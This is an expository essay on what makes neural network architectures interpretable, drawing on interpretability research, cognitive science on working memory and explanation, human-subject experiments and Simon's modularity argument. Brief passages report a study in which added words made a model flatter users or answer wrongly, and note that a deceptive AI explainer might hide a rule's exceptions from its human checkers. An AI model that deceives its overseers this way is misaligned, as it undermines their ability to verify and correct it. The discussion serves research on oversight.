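# Why Some Model Architectures Can Be Interpreted and Others Resist It

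## What is being claimed when a model is called interpretable

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on a large set of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, which take the place of instructions a programmer would once have written. The finished network may translate French or read X-rays well even though nobody can explain how it does so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to explain these mechanisms. It succeeds with some networks but not with others that are just as capable, and researchers have several theories about which aspects of a network's design make the difference.

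Those theories are hard to test while "interpretable" has no settled meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found many papers that called their models interpretable without defining the term. He thought this gave the claims a "quasi-scientific character". The complaint still has some force ten years later, but most of the confusion clears up once one asks what object a claim is about and what a person is supposed to be able to do with that object.

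### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the input.

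A burglar alarm with four sensors makes a complete example. Each sensor, x1 to x4, reads 0 or 1. Two neurons act as pair detectors:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = relu(x3 + x4 − 1)

The alarm sounds if either h1 or h2 equals 1. Only three cases can arise for h1:

| x1 + x2 | after subtracting 1 | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

So h1 equals 1 exactly when sensors 1 and 2 are both on, and by the same arithmetic h2 equals 1 exactly when sensors 3 and 4 are. The alarm therefore sounds when both sensors of at least one pair are on, which happens for 7 of the 16 possible inputs. A person can work out this rule from the weights without running the network. This hardly matters with 16 inputs, since anyone could write out the full table. With forty sensors in twenty pairs, there are over a trillion possible inputs, but the rule still fits in one sentence.

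Modern language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then has two parts. Attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, moves information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons like the alarm's, and it works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither part replaces the vector. Each takes the vector as input and adds its own result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and leaving aside some rescaling it is just a sum:

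final vector = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the vectors that each layer's attention and MLP add to it. A final step converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Because the output of a one-layer model is a sum, they could expand the whole computation into separate paths from input to output, and turn each attention head into a table of entries of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely next". They reported much less success with MLP layers. GPT-3 alternates attention and MLPs for 96 layers, so a single architecture can contain both parts that researchers could interpret and parts they could not.

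The words "feature" and "circuit" come from work on images. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "there is a curve here". A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found some that respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights leading into these neurons from simpler curve detectors were positive along the shape of the curve. The researchers used that understanding to set weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. Usage has since become stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts something as a feature only if its activation is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes what the model does. In the alarm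 network, "sensors 1 and 2 are both on" is a feature, h1 represents it, and the path from x1 and x2 through h1 to the alarm is a circuit.

Real neurons often have less clear meanings than h1. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a polysemantic neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Attention heads have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the neurons, heads and layers shown in the architecture diagram.

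### Architecture, weights and single decisions

Calling a network interpretable may be a claim about its architecture, its trained weights or one of its outputs. The architecture is the design before training: the kinds of layer, how many there are, how they connect, and any constraint on the weights. The alarm's architecture might be "four inputs, two ReLU neurons that each connect to all four, one output". This leaves eight weights open between the sensors and the neurons. In the network above, four of them are 1 and four are 0. Replacing them with eight arbitrary decimals would not change the architecture, but probably no one-sentence rule would then describe the network. So an architecture is never readable in the way that a set of weights is. It can make readable weights more likely, or guarantee them by ruling out the others, for instance by forbidding any connection between sensor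 3 and h1.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares trained weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain when nobody has the source code. In this comparison, a single decision is one run of the program. When the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the alarm sounds because sensors 1 and 2 are on, whatever sensors 3 and 4 read. This explanation of one decision is true and complete, but someone who had only it would not know that sensors 3 and 4 together could also set off the alarm.

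Interpretability research has had different aims at different times. Sharkey and colleagues describe early work on building small, readable models such as decision trees, later work on explaining particular decisions made by large networks, and more recent work, called mechanistic interpretability, on explaining how a network solves a whole class of problems. They count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. An explanation of a single run will rarely meet that standard. A theory of why some architectures can be interpreted has to be about designs that lead training towards weights people can understand to that standard.

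### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton separated three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can work through every calculation, from the input and parameters to the output, in reasonable time. *Decomposability* applies to the model's parts and means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training converges on a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep learning had no such guarantee. The alarm network is simulatable and decomposable. Algorithmic transparency does not apply to it because a person chose its weights. If training had found them, their neatness would not be evidence that training would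 find them again.

Lipton used his distinctions to challenge the view, common in 2016, that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and then they are not decomposable either. Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy. A decision tree can be enormous even when each path through it is short, so a person may be able to simulate one prediction without understanding the whole model.

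Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, turn this kind of observation into a test. They define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose, and ask for two kinds of coverage. Structural coverage requires a verified description of every part of the model, and compositional coverage requires one for every combination of parts. A regression with 10,000 inputs easily meets the structural requirement, since each input adds its coefficient times its value. But little can be said about how the inputs combine except that all 10,000 add up, which is true but unhelpful. Merry and colleagues achieve both kinds of coverage for a heart-disease model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They gather its twelve predictors into four clinical groups, and then into one overall account. How many items a person can hold in mind together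 is a question for cognitive science, and they leave it to what an audience will accept.

Merry and colleagues also apply the test to a small dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. It has 336 connections, hence 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) subsets of connections that might form a meaningful part, and they conclude that finding the right ones is intractable. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. A shuffled pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, and anyone can sort one. They also acknowledge that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove a network unexplainable. Their argument does support the more modest claim that missing connections in a sparse network suggest where one part stops and the next begins, and that a dense network lacks these clues. Whether some classes of model are provably harder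 to explain is a question for complexity theory. Merry and colleagues also usefully distinguish a model that is *explainable*, meaning that an adequate explanation exists, from one that is *explained*, meaning that somebody has produced and checked it.

Lipton's terms are still in use, though the meaning of one has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models using the same three terms, but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, this definition would include any network with published weights, even one that nobody can explain.

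### Built to be readable, or explained afterwards

Methods also differ in when they make a model interpretable. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls a method intrinsic if it acts during training to make the network easier to study, and post hoc if it starts from a trained network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) prefers a causal test, which requires the interpretable components to lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Concept bottleneck models clearly pass this test, because they first predict a set of concepts that people have named and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. They lose accuracy whenever the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Some designs recover the accuracy by adding a side channel around the bottleneck,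 but the concepts then no longer explain the whole computation. Every useful neuron in an ordinary network also lies on the computation path, so calling a model intrinsically interpretable also requires showing that its components are interpretable.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building models to be readable. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. She argues that such an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user cannot tell which. Even when the outputs match, the two models may compute them differently. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use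 to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may have used only those.

Rudin's other main claim is that choosing a readable model usually sacrifices no accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors: they predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She argues that this should happen often because finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy (she calls them the Rashomon set), and a large and varied set probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a plausible argument about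 when to expect simple models, and it gives no method for finding them.

Recent evidence is less favourable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A black box reached 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900. A predictor built only from post hoc explanations of the black box reached 0.895, so the explanations contained nearly as much information about the task as the interpretable model did. This counts against the idea that a model can be made readable without losing performance, although the difference here was small. It does not answer the faithfulness objection, because a predictor can score well and still, like ProPublica's, rely on the wrong inputs.

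Rudin's argument needs some care when applied to large neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if published, so it is not evidence about architectures. Most of her other cases use tables with meaningful columns, and no one has found a comparably short set of rules that models English. Her claim that explanations must be unfaithful also assumes that explanations are imitations of the model. A person can derive the explanation "both sensors of at least one pair are on" from the trained alarm network's weights, and it is exactly right for every input. Rudin would answer that the alarm was interpretable all along, and by her definition it was. But then the two camps disagree less than they seem to, and what matters is which trained networks have an exact or nearly exact explanation that people could find and use.

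### What a theory has to supply

A theory of why some architectures can be interpreted should name a property of the design, give a mechanism by which it helps or hinders explanation, make a prediction that could fail, and specify how to measure the result. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing definitions of interpretability for giving no guidance on how to design an interpretable model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) also calls for a definition that people can test and use to design models, and one of its conditions is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs.

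The alarm network shows how a theory could meet these demands. The property could be the number of sensors feeding each neuron, here two. The mechanism is that a reader working out h1 has four combinations to consider instead of sixteen. The theory would then predict that, among equally accurate networks, people can use the weights better when each neuron has fewer connections, as measured by the share of inputs for which they correctly predict the alarm. If readers did equally well with densely connected versions, the theory would be wrong, at least for networks of this size.

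Whether a model counts as interpretable can depend on the measure used, so a claim like "sparsity makes networks interpretable" can be true by one measure and false by another. Räuker and colleagues report that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse. But they also cite a study which found that pruning networks, or removing many of their weights, made the individual neurons no easier to interpret.

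## What cognitive science says people can follow and accept as an explanation

Whether a model is interpretable depends on what people can understand, so experiments on people could make interpretability a testable property of a design. Psychologists have measured how performance changes with quantities such as the number of variables in a problem or the length of a rule. To build a theory of architecture, researchers can find the counterpart of one of these quantities in a network and predict that readers will do better with designs that have less of it. The alarm network example included a rough prediction of this kind, about the number of sensors feeding each neuron, but it didn't explain how many sensors would make the difficulty serious or whether sensors were the right thing to count.

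### How many things a person can relate at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed the later evidence and put the figure at about four. Each item is a chunk, a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most readers but only four to someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. The limit appears only when an experiment stops people from building larger chunks. Cowan also lists seven opposing views, including the view that memory is limited by time rather than space. The exact number depends on the task. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three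 chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. When ordered recall was scored strictly, the total number of words set the limit instead.

The hard part of reading a network is working out how its weights act together, not memorizing them, since they are on a screen. The closest evidence on this comes from *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005). The researchers gave bar graphs of made-up results on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students, all used to reading such data, who had to choose the right form of a sentence describing each graph. A two-way interaction might be that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. Each further variable changes how the earlier ones combine, so nobody can get the description right by taking the variables one at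 a time. The researchers kept the amount of material roughly constant, for instance by comparing one three-way interaction, shown in eight bars, with two two-way interactions that had eight bars in total.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On a five-way interaction, these experienced people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can relate about four variables at once, at most. When it announced the study, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving out some variables. A person reading a network could easily leave out variables in the same way.

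The limit applies to variables that a person has to consider *together*. The alarm has four sensors, but a reader can work out the first pair, forget it, and then work out the second, so they consider only two sensors at a time. If both neurons read all four sensors with arbitrary weights, whether sensor 1 makes a difference can depend on the other three. The reader then has to consider all four together, which is already at the limit, and neurons in large language models read thousands of values.

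Counting connections is too crude, though. A neuron might add up twenty sensors with equal weights and respond when at least ten are on. It has twenty connections, but its output depends on a single variable, the number of sensors that are on. A theory should therefore count the variables that still interact after the reader has split and grouped as much as possible. It would then predict that readers get much worse at forecasting the output once this number passes four. If they could forecast it just as well with six or seven, the theory would be wrong.

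Grouping also hides information about the parts. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates Halford's account of this with velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat velocity as one variable, the position of a pointer on a dial, but the pointer alone does not show how velocity would change if the trip took longer. Similarly, a reader who treats five hundred neurons as "the French detector" can follow the rest of the network more easily, but cannot say what would happen if one of those neurons changed. This matters least when the contents of a group have little to do with anything outside it. Cowan's definition of a chunk is close to the definition of a module, and Herbert Simon's argument that people can grasp systems made of nearly separate parts builds on the same idea.

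### Rules that are hard to find and rules that are hard to follow

Two rules with the same number of variables can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, a second alarm might sound when an odd number of its four sensors are on, a rule computer scientists call parity. The first alarm also has four sensors and sounds for nearly the same number of inputs, but its rule seems much simpler.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, offered a way to measure the difference. He showed 215 people pictures of amoebas that varied in yes-or-no features, such as the size or shading of the nucleus. For each concept, they had 10 to 20 seconds to view the amoebas sorted into members and non-members of a new species, then classified them one by one from memory. The 41 types of concept covered every logically distinct rule with three or four features and two to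 four positive examples.

Feldman compared people's accuracy on each concept with its Boolean complexity, which is the number of literals in the shortest formula for it. A literal is one mention of a feature or of its absence. "Small and dark, or small and light" reduces to "small", so its complexity is 1. "Small and dark, or large and light" cannot be shortened, so its complexity is 4. People made more mistakes as the number of literals rose. Complexity and whether the smaller or the larger group of amoebas was labeled "examples" together explained about half of the variance in performance. Feldman calls the relationship between complexity and accuracy an empirical law, but acknowledges that the unexplained half suggests strategies he had not identified.

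The two alarms come out very differently on this measure:

| | Both sensors of at least one pair are on | An odd number of sensors are on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that set off the alarm, out of 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Literals if a formula lists every such input | 28 | 32 |
| Literals in the shortest formula | 4 | 16 |
| Shortest formula with 40 sensors | 40 | at least 1,600 |

The first rule is "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4", which mentions each sensor once. The second rule needs more literals because the total is odd when the first pair is odd and the second even, or the first even and the second odd. A pair is odd when exactly one of its sensors is on, and even when both or neither are. The formula has to include all four of these conditions, and each takes four literals to write.

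Yet anyone who knows the word "odd" can state the second rule in a few words, and it gets no longer with forty sensors. Boolean complexity measures length in a language that has only AND, OR and NOT. Feldman's participants had little chance of using a better one, since few people look at an amoeba and ask whether it has an odd number of the features "large", "dark" and "round". Neurons work in yet another language, which consists of adding numbers and cutting off the negative ones. If s is the number of sensors that are on, four ReLU neurons can compute parity:

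output = relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1) + 2 relu(s − 2) − 2 relu(s − 3)

As s increases from 0 to 4, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. This is fairly compact, although every neuron needs input from all four sensors. A theory that predicts readable networks from short rules must therefore specify the language in which the rules are written. The more general measure of description length has the same problem.

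Parity also shows that "understanding" a rule can mean either following it or finding it. Once explained, the parity rule is easy to follow. A person goes along the row of sensors and switches between "even" and "odd" each time one is on. They have to remember only one thing, so the limit of four variables does not apply. Finding the rule from examples is hard. Researchers who look at the inputs that activate a neuron and try to guess what they have in common are much like the people sorting amoebas. Feldman's result predicts that they will guess right more often when the neuron's rule is short in words they already have. An architecture could make rules easier to find without making them easier to follow, or the reverse.

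### Which explanations people accept

People's preferences among explanations can also lead them to accept a wrong one. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which participants explained an alien patient's symptoms. One disease could account for both symptoms, or two diseases could account for one each, and Lombrozo varied how common the diseases were. The one-disease explanation was simpler because it had fewer causes, and people did not choose the two-disease explanation over it until the base rates favoured two diseases by a factor of about four.

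People's preference for simple explanations has exceptions. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple and a complex explanation. They strongly preferred the simple one when one cause or two could explain two separate effects, but only modestly when one cause or two could explain a single effect. With a third causal structure, they preferred the complex one. Simplicity also depends on which causes people count. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) calls a count of every cause in an explanation "node simplicity". Another possible measure counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. By that measure, a long chain of features with a single starting point is still simple, so people might accept explanations of deep networks more readily than explanations with many separate inputs.

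Lombrozo's result suggests that people interpreting a neuron that responds to cats and sometimes to cars would tend to call it a cat neuron and dismiss the cars as noise, even when two meanings are more probable than one. This preference for simple explanations does no harm with a monosemantic neuron, because the simple answer is correct. So an architecture with more monosemantic neurons should make people's labels more accurate even if it doesn't improve their reasoning. Researchers could test this by building neurons with known meanings and asking people to label them.

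In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed several decades of research on everyday explanation. He found that people rarely expect a complete cause and instead want a selection of causes. A statistical regularity doesn't satisfy them without a cause. They also ask contrastive questions, so "Why did this happen?" usually means "Why did this happen instead of what I expected?" *Explainable AI* (2017) treats this as an opportunity, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a contrastive question is often easier to answer because it requires knowing only the difference between the two cases.

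Both alarms sound when the sensors read 1, 1, 0, 1, and both stay silent when they read 1, 0, 0, 1. For either design, "sensor 2" answers why the alarm sounded in the first case and not the second. Inside the networks, only h1 changes between the two cases in the pair alarm, while in the parity network s falls from 3 to 2 and three of the four neurons change. One can count the internal values that differ between a case and its contrast in any architecture, and based on Miller's findings, we would expect people to find explanations easier when that number is small. But like any explanation of a single decision, "sensor 2" leaves out the rest of the rule, and here it doesn't distinguish the two alarms.

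Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people are unreliable judges of whether they understand something. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. They overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the feeling of understanding is an especially poor guide in interpretability, which is mostly about mechanisms. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well. One proposed reason is that people confuse knowing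 how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know which button to press.

The feeling of understanding is somewhat informative. In the study of interacting variables, confidence fell along with performance as the problems got harder, and people lowered their zipper ratings after trying to explain. Attempting a task seems to correct the feeling at least partly, but if people have to attempt a task anyway, researchers might as well score it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should be judged by how well it predicts what the model will do under changed conditions. One of its examples is a translation system whose errors could come from gender directly or from profession acting as a stand-in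 for gender. Both interpretations are reproducible and differ only in what they predict for unfamiliar kinds of input, so only those predictions can show which one to act on.

### Two experiments with readable models

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, brought the idea of chunks into machine learning and listed what might matter about them, including their number, their form and how they combine. Two large experiments then tested several of these factors on people using explanations.

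Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analyzed results from the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about food or medicine for imaginary aliens. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or decide whether changing one input would change the answer. The experimenters varied the length of the rule sets, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same input condition appeared.

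New concepts slowed people down most. Each added about six seconds, and their total effect was around 20 seconds, compared with around 10 for longer rule sets. Repeated conditions had no significant effect. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept on its own line and then referred to it by name than when the same conditions were written out inside longer rules. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, so people had little chance to make up the time spent learning it.

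None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters had told participants to put accuracy first, so participants probably took longer on the harder versions instead of making more errors. With a deadline, they might have made more. Participants did make more mistakes on questions about changed inputs than on simple prediction, whatever the form of the rules. This matters for interpretability because researchers often want to know what would happen if something were different.

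For architecture, the results suggest that having one feature feed many later parts of a network adds little effort for readers, while unfamiliar intermediate features add a lot. They also count against a simple version of the argument for modules, because dividing a computation into named parts does not automatically make it faster to follow, and can make it slower if the names are new and each part appears only once or twice.

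*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. People estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that had either two inputs or eight. Some saw the coefficients, and others saw only the prediction. With one exception, the experimenters chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

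As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. An eight-input linear model is a textbook example of a transparent model, yet showing people all eight coefficients made them the worst at guessing its output, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

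The experimenters also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not, both in the first experiment and in a second with lower prices. In a third, people estimated all the prices themselves before using the model, and those who could see the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the odd apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. A plausible explanation is that people focusing on the coefficients were overloaded with information and overlooked the bathrooms.

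One line of text removed the harm, so it would be premature to conclude that transparency is harmful. The experiments do show that predicting a model and catching its mistakes are separate skills, and that a design can improve the first while making the second worse. Anyone who claims that an architecture is interpretable should therefore name the task. Both studies used small, readable models or handwritten rules, so their results apply to neural networks only if someone can first extract a similarly readable explanation from the network. People have also rated the neurons of vision models with different designs, which tests the effect of architecture more directly.

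### Whether people can learn a model's concepts

The limits described so far are all measured in chunks, and people can learn new chunks. A child who doesn't know the word "odd" has to keep track of sixteen literals that an adult treats as one idea. If readers can learn whatever concepts a network uses, then today's difficulty comes more from our vocabulary than from the architecture.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised expert players, and may have followed from a pattern that people had no concept of. They propose inventing words for such concepts, each general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. A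 long description could replace a word, but without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and would struggle to form a word like "courthouse". They also think that new words protect against wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the sentiment neuron. A new name would have reminded people that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from ours, which would help counter the preference for simple explanations.

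The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and kept those that seemed new and that another AI system could learn. Four grandmasters each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

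These percentages are based on few puzzles. Each grandmaster attempted 12 or 16 per stage, so the gains were five, three, two and one additional correct answers. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty between stages, and the study describes no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. Still, the players' comments suggest that the ideas were new to them. One called a plan "not natural" after seeing it worked out. People can probably learn some machine concepts, at least if they are among the world's best at the subject and the concepts have already passed a test of teachability.

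Giving a concept a name is easier than understanding it, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a language model by training only the vectors that represent those words. The words could make the model flatter the user or give wrong answers. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, and tested the reply by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some replies, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", produced the intended behaviour even though, to a person, they seemed unrelated to it. With such a word, people can control a concept without understanding it.

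The objection weakens any theory that sets a fixed limit at four connections or sixteen literals. But the number of new concepts still matters, because learning each one takes time, as the alien rule sets showed. How often the network uses a concept also matters, because a rarely used concept isn't worth the effort of learning. An architecture that reuses a few hundred unfamiliar features everywhere should be learnable in the way a technical field is, whereas one in which every circuit has its own features would require people to learn new concepts for each circuit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, which would increase the effort required.

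### When an AI system does the explaining

A stronger objection is that nobody needs to read the weights. AI systems already automate parts of interpretability research. If one can study a network and report the result in plain language, the limits on what people can follow may apply only to the final summary.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people how it works. Over a conversation, it would track what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to fit. A chess model might set puzzles just beyond a player's ability. Researchers might also question a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. These proposals have not yet been tested in experiments, but good teaching does help people overcome the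 limits described above, mostly by choosing the right chunks and introducing them in a sensible order.

Interactive explanation makes architectures harder to compare. If readers understand network A better than network B, the reason might be the design, the explainer's skill, or the questions users asked. Kim and colleagues recognize that controlled comparisons become difficult when the user's replies are part of the method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same problem and a more serious one, that a model's fluent reasons for an output need not match the computation that produced it. The illusion of explanatory depth may also get worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people partly mistake what they could easily look up, or ask an AI, for what they know themselves, and predicts that the problem will grow as answers become easier to get.

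Suppose an AI system examines an alarm network with forty sensors and thousands of arbitrary-looking weights, and reports a rule with four chunks. The network may really follow that rule, even though no human had been able to find it. In that case the limits on reading weights did not matter, and it was a mistake to call the network uninterpretable. Or there may be no short rule that fits, and the summary has left something out. The summaries could be identical in both cases. So with an AI explainer, people no longer need to be able to read each neuron, but the network must still have a short and accurate description for the explainer to report.

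A person can check the summary with the same test as before, using it to predict the alarm on inputs that the explainer did not choose. The test works whoever wrote the explanation, but it is weak against rare exceptions. If the rule fails on one input in a million, a thousand random checks will miss the failure about 99.9% of the time. An honest explainer would mention the exception if it had found it, but a deceptive one might deliberately leave it out. Kim and colleagues concede that their conversational approach may be the wrong tool for deceptive models in high-stakes settings, and recommend methods that inspect the network directly. For those methods, it still matters whether the architecture has parts that a person or a trusted system can examine.

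## Modularity: explaining a network part by part

People can relate about four variables at once, so an explanation of a large network has to let its reader ignore nearly all of the network most of the time. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) showed that this is safe when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible.

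His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but each room is divided into cubicles by thin partitions that let heat through easily. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at a single temperature within a few hours, though the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is equally warm. A room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building's slower changes.

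A module in a neural network is a group of parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. If a network has modules, a researcher could study one in detail and replace the others with a short summary, which leaves far fewer interactions to examine. For example, a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs that might interact. If those parts are divided into 100 groups of ten, the 100 groups into ten larger groups, and those ten into a single group, there are 111 groups with 45 pairs in each, or 4,995 pairs in all.

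Simon's paper also makes a separate argument about evolution, using the example of two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. Tempus has to start over whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. This may explain why modular systems are common in nature, but the argument depends on unfinished work falling apart. Training a neural network repeatedly adjusts all its weights at once, so there are no unfinished assemblies to fall apart. Modular networks could therefore be easier to understand even if training has no tendency to produce them.

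Simon left open the possibility that the world looks modular to us because we can't understand whatever isn't modular. The circuits that researchers have explained could give a misleading picture of networks for the same reason.

### Where taking a system apart fails

In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict even when there are few of them. Neural networks have this problem whenever a neuron is close to its threshold. If its other inputs add up to almost exactly the value at which it switches on, a connection with a weight of 0.01 can determine whether it does.

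In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson studied how biologists take systems apart. They distinguished *decomposition*, which identifies the component tasks, from *localization*, which assigns each task to a physical part. Both steps can go wrong. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes a typical history. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the brain. Carl Wernicke then divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas. Later researchers often find feedback between such areas and arrive at what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, in which each part has its own job but other parts adjust how it works.

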